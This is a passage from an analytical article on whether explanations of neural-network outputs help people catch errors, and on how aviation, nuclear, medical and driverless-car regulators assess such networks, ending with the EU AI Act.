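The written explanations had the best average but did the most harm when the system was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the system was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so they would lower the average if the system were right less than about 58% of the time. If the operator is there to catch the system's errors, the results for wrong predictions matter most. The explanations came from GPT-4V, a model from 2023. A newer model might describe a mole more accurately, but it might also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

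Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs. The doctors were right 11.5% of the time on their own. Seeing only the system's prediction raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, and seeing the written explanation raised it by 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to medical expertise. Medical students relied more on the system on the same task, which supports this view. But these doctors had little accuracy to lose, whereas Jabbour's clinicians started at 73% and lost 11 points.

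### Why a plausible explanation persuades

In the melanoma experiment, the language model wrote its explanation after another network had made the prediction, so it generated supporting explanations for wrong predictions as well as right ones. In one case, the network misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma. The language model then matched the mole's features to the standard warning signs, with remarks such as "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

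Bayes' rule shows why such an argument should not change anyone's mind:

odds that the prediction is right, given a convincing explanation = prior odds × P(convincing | right)/P(convincing | wrong).

The system was right on ten photographs and wrong on two, so the prior odds that it is right are 5 to 1. If its explanations are convincing 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a convincing explanation leaves the odds at 5 to 1. A reader who becomes more confident after reading one is wrongly treating its fluency as new evidence that the system is right.

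Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people do this. Accepting a story that connects visible features to a conclusion takes less effort than interpreting a heatmap. The story can also change what people see, because someone who has just read "irregular border" may find one in an ambiguous picture. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the participants without medical training found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

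One proposed remedy is to have users commit to their own answer before they see the system's. When doctors saw the system's advice first, the share of them who were right only when the system was right rose by 19 percentage points with written explanations. But final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the case for this remedy is still modest.

### The dispute over single cases in medicine

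Before most of these experiments, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current methods could not support decisions about individual patients. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot tell whether the network recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place, and relies on intuition to decide. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough validation, on the developer's own data and elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use. The University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI* (2024) quotes a similar view from the ethicist Melissa McCradden, who calls a requirement to explain each prediction "problematic" at present.

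Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the kidney problem mainly concerns images. Unlike a single pixel, a patient's glucose level has meaning on its own, so a doctor who sees that a model dismissed a worrying blood test has a reason to distrust that prediction. The researchers add that p-values are also misused, and the usual response is to train people better rather than to give up significance tests.

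The point about named variables is sound, but using them does not guarantee better decisions. The words highlighted in the review experiment also had meanings, yet highlighting them did not help people more than showing a confidence score.

Some studies did find a benefit. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw little more than its diagnosis. Part of the 7.2-point difference arose because the model was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned in steps and on 15 when it did not. After adjustment for this, the radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better. The reasoning had no significant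 effect when the analysis included only cases on which all versions of the model were equally right or wrong, but this restriction also removed many cases in which the advice could have made a difference.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures for wrong diagnoses give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw faulty reasoning for it, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw no reasoning. In a third format, the model ranked five diagnoses and gave a short justification for each. Radiologists then accepted a wrong first choice much more often, 63% of the time when its justification was correct and 80% when it was not.

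Other positive results also fail to show that explanations help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, enough to raise a person's chance of being correct from 70% to 73%. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so it could not show whether people would catch an error.

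### Engineers looking for faults

Explanations that are too weak to judge a single decision by can still reveal a pattern across many. Suppose heatmaps highlight the bones in 30% of a faulty network's chest X-rays and 10% of a sound network's. One such heatmap only triples the odds that the network is faulty. If 30 heatmaps out of 100 highlight the bones, the odds rise by a factor of nearly five million, assuming the images are independent. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment saw at most three cases from the biased model and had to diagnose a patient each time. An engineer reviewing several hundred of the same heatmaps would probably have noticed the highlighted bones.

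Engineers can also check a suspicion before anyone depends on the system, when a false alarm takes some of their time but harms no patient. LIME's explanations helped students in this way to identify snow as the wolf classifier's cue. Cinà and colleagues point out that developers can discard a clinically implausible model before they pay for a trial. Ghassemi agrees on this use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of her talks, recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring systems.

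Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, describe two tools for this work in the car industry, where safety standards require engineers to identify the situations in which a system might be unsafe. The older tool, HUDD, works as follows:

1. It produces a heatmap for every test image that the network got wrong.
2. It groups images with similar heatmaps.
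3. An engineer looks at a few images from each group and identifies what they share. For a network that tracks a driver's gaze, one group might consist of closed eyes.
4. The tool finds new images that resemble each group, and engineers label them and retrain the network.

The newer tool, SAFE, uses a separate, general-purpose image network to group the images by their visual features. It needs no heatmaps and no access to the network under test. In trials on six networks, retraining with SAFE improved accuracy by up to 35%, and SAFE performed better overall than HUDD. Grouping the errors therefore seems to matter more than explaining them. Both tools start from errors that a test has already exposed, so neither can find a shortcut that works throughout the test set.

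### Explanations as certification evidence

In January 2026, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, proposed using explanations as evidence for certification. They compare explanation to structural inspection, because it can show why a model behaves as it does and not merely how well it did on past tests. They want regulators to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", with a record that investigators could follow after an accident. Their framework has three pillars:

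- Physics-grounded explanations, which experts compare with conservation laws, stability properties and other established knowledge.
- Stress tests that track how explanations change under unfamiliar or extreme conditions.
- Uncertainty estimates that treat inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

The proposal argues for the framework but offers no trial of it. Its comparison with structural inspection also sets a high standard, because an inspector can try a crack detector on metal parts with cracks of known size and measure how many it misses. The equivalent test for explanations is to plant a fault in a network and see whether they help people find it. LIME exposed a network's reliance on snow, but heatmaps did not stop the biased model from misleading clinicians, and integrated gradients missed the planted phrase in Shakhovska and colleagues' language model.

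The first pillar is the most promising, because engineers often know how a physical quantity should behave. But where they can write that knowledge down as a property, a verifier may be able to prove directly that the network has it, as with the networks that estimate the life of aircraft parts. A proof is stronger evidence than an attribution, which may not even show whether raising an input raises the output. Engineers have no conservation law to check against when a network recognises pedestrians or tumours.

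Shakhovska and colleagues' experiments partly test the second pillar. Their stability measure detected a model trained on too little data, which conformal coverage had missed. But the measure stayed almost the same when the news changed and coverage fell, and it would have let a sabotaged model qualify.

The third pillar, which treats inconsistent attributions as a warning, has the least support. Random sampling can make attributions inconsistent even when the network is certain and correct. Attributions can also be perfectly consistent when the network always relies on the same shortcut. Before using inconsistency as a warning, a developer would have to test it like any other run-time monitor.

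Vinuesa and colleagues accept that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and they call for rigorous validation of the explanations. They also expect explanations to help doctors make final decisions "more confidently", which is a benefit only if the confidence is justified. In the skin experiments, written explanations brought doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy, but moved the confidence of people without medical training further from their accuracy when the system was wrong.

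In a safety case, explanations are more useful for choosing tests than as proof of safety. If heatmaps suggest that a chest X-ray network responds to bone density, the developer can add a claim that the network diagnoses pneumonia equally well at every age, and support that claim with error counts for younger and older patients.

A claim that operators will catch the remaining errors also needs measurements to support it. Suppose a network is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If operators accept 30% of its errors, as Spitzer's radiologists did when they saw faulty reasoning, three cases in 10,000 end in a wrong decision. If they accept 80%, as with the ranked list and a faulty justification, eight do. But the radiologists' AI was wrong in 20% to 35% of cases, and an operator who sees one error in 1,000 cases may be less alert. Collecting 100 errors to measure the acceptance rate under realistic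 conditions would take about 100,000 cases.

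## How regulators assess neural networks

Regulators who cannot predict a neural network's behavior from its weights have to rely on other evidence. What they require varies by field, mainly because fields differ in how much harm a failure does and how easy that harm is to measure.

| Field | Main evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Development process, backed by tests | Anything above the middle assurance levels |
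| Nuclear power | Argument that the plant stays safe if the network fails | Whether the other safeguards are independent |
| Medicine | Likeness to an existing device, sometimes a clinical trial | Other hospitals and later versions |
| Driverless cars | Operating record | Rare accidents and unfamiliar roads |

Regulators have so far given mathematical proof only a supporting role in assessing neural networks. In aviation, where they have gone furthest in writing rules for these networks, it is one of several methods under study.

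### Learning assurance

EASA, the European aviation regulator, set out its approach in the concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper describes the evidence EASA expects from applicants while formal rules are being prepared. Its central idea is learning assurance, the planned work that gives adequate confidence that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished network must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalize to data it has not seen, and remain robust.

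Conventional development assurance looks for mistakes in requirements, design and code, but in a neural network the mistake may be a gap in the training data. If the training images for a runway detector included no snow-covered runways, a reviewer could not discover the omission from the network's weights, but could find it by checking a list of the conditions the images cover.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V for the network, which makes a W. For the runway detector, the process might look like this:

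1. Engineers write requirements for the network as a whole, such as the share of runways it must find. They also define its operational design domain, perhaps daylight, no snow and a distance of up to five kilometres.
2. They collect and label images, check that the images cover the whole domain, and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
3. They train several versions and use the tuning set to choose one.
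4. They freeze its weights and run it on the test set.
5. They convert it for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They install it and test the complete system against the requirements from step 1.

The fifth step should be separate because converting a network can change individual decisions while accuracy stays almost the same, as Rane's experiments with 8-bit networks showed. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to compare the installed network with the trained version after integration, because they cannot check its fidelity one piece of software or hardware at a time. If the applicant later changes the computer or the development tools, the old approval does not carry over automatically, and EASA expects an analysis of which evidence has to be produced again.

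For the fourth step, EASA wants a measurable limit on how much worse the network could do in service than in testing, called a generalisation bound. A simple one comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If a frozen network runs on n independent test images, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln 20/(2n)).

With 10,000 images and a test error rate of 2%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 3.2%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The bound also assumes that the test images come from the same conditions as the images in flight. Conformal prediction relies on the same assumption, which may not hold when the season changes. Applicants can add theoretical arguments about the network's complexity or robustness, and EASA has funded a research project, MLEAP, on practical ways to do this. EASA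 cautions in its concept paper that current technology may not be ready for some of the paper's objectives.

Like DO-178C, learning assurance provides evidence about the development process and does not demonstrate a particular failure rate. But learning assurance has almost no record of safe flight, whereas software developed under DO-178C has flown safely for years.

### Explanations for developers and for pilots

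EASA asks for two kinds of explanation. Development explainability is for engineers, assessors and accident investigators, who need to understand a model well enough to find its faults. Operational explainability is for the system's users, who must receive explanations in time and at the right level of detail.

Suppose a traffic detector often misses white gliders in front of clouds. Its developers may spend weeks comparing the images in which it missed them, and information about the network's inner layers could help. A pilot has a few seconds and needs to know where the other aircraft is and whether the detector is working properly, so a picture of the inner layers would only distract them.

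EASA's definition requires both kinds of explanation to be "understandable, reliable, and relevant". Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps as one technique an applicant might use, but many heatmaps would fail the requirement to be reliable. Some hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights, and in Jabbour's experiment heatmaps did not stop clinicians from following a biased model. An applicant who relies on heatmaps should therefore have to show that they are faithful and that pilots make better decisions with them.

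EASA accepts that developers may be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. The applicant then has to address the remaining risk in another way, for example with a run-time monitor. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, that would exclude nearly every network that processes camera images. EASA's position is easier to apply, but it makes approval depend on the quality of the safeguards around the network.

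The framework also requires systems to record data for monitoring in service and investigating accidents. It does not treat a human operator as a sufficient safeguard. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs training, alerts and a workable way to take over. The experiments on overreliance support that warning.

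### Which assurance levels are open to networks

Besides its design assurance level, each AI system has an AI level, which reflects how much authority it has.

| AI level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | A person decides and acts, with help from the system |
| 2 | The system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees all of them and can override them |
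| 3A | The system decides and acts, with a person as safeguard |
| 3B | The system decides and acts without supervision |

The 2024 concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system before 2050.

EASA does not yet allow neural networks at the two highest design assurance levels, A and B, which cover functions whose failure would probably kill someone. Networks that learn from labelled examples can qualify at Level D and at Level C, which covers functions whose failure would significantly reduce safety margins. Networks that learn from unlabelled data can qualify only at Level D. EASA set these limits because experience is limited and nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

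In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes build a Level B function from two independent items that each meet only Level C, because the function would fail only if both items failed together. EASA does not allow this reduction for the parts of a machine learning component, so engineers cannot use it to get around the limit. This caution makes sense because two networks trained on similar data may fail on the same inputs, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

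Some researchers have tried to apply DO-178C to neural networks without new guidance. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a network can satisfy the limited subset of objectives that applies at Level D. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempts Level C, which also calls for low-level requirements, meaning requirements precise enough to program from. It counts the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, so an assessor can check that the code uses the right weights.

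This shifts the difficulty to showing that the weights fulfil the higher requirement of recognising runway signs, which the case study does by testing. In conventional software, a reviewer could also read the low-level requirements and judge whether they made sense, but here testing has to replace that review too.

### Standards first or applications first

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prefers to write general guidance before it approves products. It published roadmaps in 2020 and 2023 and developed its concept papers from them. Companies that apply before the rules are ready agree on special conditions with EASA based on those papers.

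The FAA starts with products and intends general standards to follow from experience. Since about 2022 it has encouraged companies to propose real functions. It settles new questions in an Issue Paper, which records how a particular applicant may show compliance. The FAA published its own roadmap in 2024, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its main principles. Applicants should use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate. They should begin with functions that can do little harm, and can gain experience on drones, cargo flights and experimental aircraft. Designers remain responsible, and the FAA warns against talking about AI as if it were a person.

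Both authorities agree that an aircraft's network must not keep learning in flight. The FAA calls a network with fixed weights "learned" and one that keeps adapting "learning", and its initial approvals cover only learned networks. A learning network could change from the version that passed the tests, and two aircraft of the same type could end up behaving differently.

They disagree more about what an assessor should examine. The FAA has criticised the draft of a joint international standard for paying too much attention to the development process and too little to the network that will actually fly. It wants applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and supply evidence for each:

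- how closely its outputs match the expected ones in the data;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- the error to expect in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover every valid input.

The FAA's position is reasonable, because a careful team can follow every step of a process and still train a network that relies on a shortcut. But most of these characteristics are statistical, so the 3/n rule limits what tests can establish about them. Sensitivity to small changes is an exception, because a verifier can sometimes prove a limit on it. EASA is considering formal methods, run-time monitors and automatic test generation as ways to meet its objectives.

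The European route gives every applicant the same list of objectives but takes years to complete. An Issue Paper can be ready sooner, but it covers only one function and may not help the next applicant much. A manufacturer that sells in both markets may also have to produce two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that this duplication could make some products uneconomic, and they recommend joint pilot projects and wider use of the existing agreement that lets each authority accept the other's findings.

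### Collins's cruise-level adviser

The clearest US example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends the best cruising altitude. It uses a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Pilots already had ways to choose an altitude, but Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at Collins, said at a panel that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (reported in Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

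The adviser only makes recommendations, which the pilot can reject, so Collins and the FAA classified it at Level D, the lowest level with any assurance requirements. They could work out what evidence a network needs without putting a flight at much risk.

Collins began with a white paper for the FAA that described the network's design, purpose and operational design domain. The paper also explained where the training data came from and how the training worked, including the tools and settings, and gave test results on accuracy and reliability. After more than a year of work, Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved Issue Paper. The agreement applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one part of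 a larger program.

An approved Issue Paper is an agreement about evidence, so it does not by itself certify any equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude from the case that networks can gain approval under existing processes if the applicant supplies good data and analysis. This conclusion is fair for this kind of function, but several things made the case easy.

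A conventional algorithm can do the same job as the adviser, so engineers can in principle calculate the right answer for any test input, whereas a person has to label a camera image. The consequences of a bad answer are also mild. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours without a failure would confirm the rate permitted for minor failures, while Level C would take a hundred times as long. Finally, a pilot can ignore a strange recommendation, and the adviser can switch itself off without consequence.

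### European rules, the joint standard and PilotEye at the end of 2026

None of the main European documents was final by early December 2026, and the best-known product still had no announced approval.

| Document or product | Earlier plan | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07, EASA's proposed rules | Second proposal to follow | Comments closed in March 2026; responses still due in September |
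| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Last paper under the 2023 roadmap | Proposed issue only; comments closed in August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, joint standard | Publication in June 2026 | Draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 |
| PilotEye traffic detector | Certification in 2023 | No certification announced |

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. It would limit the criticality of AI systems at first, forbid learning during operation, and require organisations to set measurable performance indicators and monitor for deviations in service. In September 2026, EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will connect the general specifications to the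 existing rules for each branch of aviation. Until both are complete, applicants have guidance and project-by-project conditions but no finished European rules for AI in aircraft.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June, with ten weeks for comments. It extends the second issue to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 systems, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. EASA still listed it as "Proposed Issue 3" on its website in early December.

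ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to be a single standard for machine learning that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic accept, as DO-178C is for conventional software. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International, its US counterpart, has worked on it since 2019. The committee's slides from August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a planned publication date of June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's page for the committee, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The accompanying reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are listed for June 2027.

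The first edition will cover only supervised networks trained before installation, at Levels C and D. If the hazard analysis calls for a higher level, a developer cannot use the standard. The standard also leaves out information security and human factors. The draft treats graphics processors as hardware that fails at random, so it seems to rely on the existing hardware rules to deal with the missing fault lists and timing data that troubled Daedalean. Each authority must also recognise the standard after it is published. The FAA has its objection about process, and EASA worried that the text would arrive too late for its rulemaking.

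PilotEye's certification has been pending the longest. Daedalean developed the system with the US avionics maker Avidyne. It uses a camera on the aircraft to look for other traffic, including gliders that carry no transmitter, and alerts the pilot. Its neural network's weights are fixed. The companies chose Level C, one level above that of Collins's adviser. The FAA and EASA have assessed the system in parallel to keep their requirements consistent.

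The expected certification date has moved repeatedly. Thurber (2022), in *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics*, reported that Avidyne expected certification in 2023. In February 2024 the trade publication AIN (2024) gave the target as the end of that year or early 2025, and in June 2025 AIN (2025) gave it as the end of 2025. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article published that autumn by the US pilots' association AOPA, reported that the detector had passed two of four audits, that the third had begun in the summer, and that no authority had yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. In January 2026 the drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, and Destinus (2026) promised to continue the civil work. No report of certification has followed.

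The makers expected to certify the product in one year, but it had spent more than four years in the process, at a level two steps below the highest. The lack of settled rules probably explains part of the delay, because the authorities had to develop their tests while assessing the product. The change of owner may have added to the delay more recently.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government report published in June 2026, covers work from 2021 to 2024 and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

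### Nuclear power

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers principles, not binding requirements. It advises developers to start from established safety engineering and adjust their precautions to the consequences of an AI failure and the system's autonomy. Both would be low for a network that sorts inspection photographs for an engineer and high for one that controls a reactor's cooling.

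Nuclear plants have an advantage over aircraft here, because a reactor can usually be shut down and has a separate system for doing so. Suppose a network that controls a cooling pump makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the shutdown system fails on one demand in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the shutdown system will fail to respond to an error only once in ten million hours. The safety case then depends mostly on conventional equipment that assessors know how to examine.

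The network's quality still matters. At one error in 1,000 hours, the reactor would shut down about nine times a year, and each shutdown would be expensive and put the plant through an unnecessary transient. The calculation also assumes that the network and the shutdown system fail independently. Engineers have to demonstrate this, because the calculation no longer holds if both read the same faulty sensor.

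### Medicine

Medical regulators have approved far more neural networks than aviation authorities have. The US Food and Drug Administration had more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices on its public list by early 2025, most of them for radiology. Most of the listed devices were authorised through a procedure in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This procedure seldom requires a randomised trial, so the number of devices on the list is poor evidence that they improve patients' health.

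The Swedish mammography trial is much stronger evidence. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in The Lancet, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their images read either by two radiologists without AI or by radiologists working with an AI system. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

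Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, with no increase in false alarms. The remaining cancers, called interval cancers, were found between screenings. These matter most to patients because screening missed them or they grew quickly. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

To see how the two results fit together, suppose a standard group has 100 cancers, 74 found at screening and 26 afterwards (interval cancers). An AI group of the same size would have 12% fewer interval cancers, or about 23. Since these make up 19.5% of the AI group's cancers, screening must have found about 95. That is 21 more early detections but only three fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 18 would probably have appeared at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused harm.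 Longer follow-up could help distinguish between the two.

The trial measured what happened when radiologists used the network, without requiring anyone to explain it. Critics of explanation requirements, such as Ghassemi and colleagues, had recommended this kind of evidence. The trial was possible because breast cancer, unlike catastrophic airliner failure, is common enough for researchers to compare numbers of cases. The result applies to one system in one country's screening programme, so other hospitals and later versions need their own evidence.

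### Driverless cars

The most persuasive evidence that driverless cars are safe comes from driving them on public roads. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and states such as California decide whether a car may carry passengers without a driver. Once a state gives permission, a company can build up a driving record that no test track could provide.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the longest such record. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and reported that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). People cause injury crashes often enough that a difference this large over so many miles is very unlikely to be due to chance.

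A low death rate is harder to demonstrate because deaths are rare. By the 3/n rule, if an event never happens in 270 million miles, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below one per 90 million miles. The United States has roughly one road death per 80 to 90 million miles driven, so even 270 million miles without a death would barely show that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Miles driven with old software are also weaker evidence about the current version.

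An average can also hide a problem that occurs in particular conditions. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that there were no collisions. After the ban, it stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month, the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, as Carscoops (2026) reported.

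California responded by narrowing the operational design domain and leaving the rest of the service running. That is a sensible use of an operating record, because good results on city streets are weak evidence of safety in freeway construction zones. It also involves the public in gathering the evidence. For cars, this can be defended by comparison with human drivers, who injure people every day. An airline can't make the same argument, because the systems a neural network would replace are already extremely safe.

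### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies across industries and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest general requirements are for high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in many regulated products. Developers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness.

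Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous, and the arrangements for human oversight. They must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so a manufacturer can comply without making the network's internals understandable. For a hospital, a statement that accuracy falls on images from a certain scanner may be more useful than a heatmap. Separate provisions require that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and give people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation.

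The EU's AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Its Article 108 changed the EU's basic aviation regulation so that new aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response. Cars have a similar arrangement under their own approval rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most high-risk requirements, and 2 August 2027 for those covering AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.
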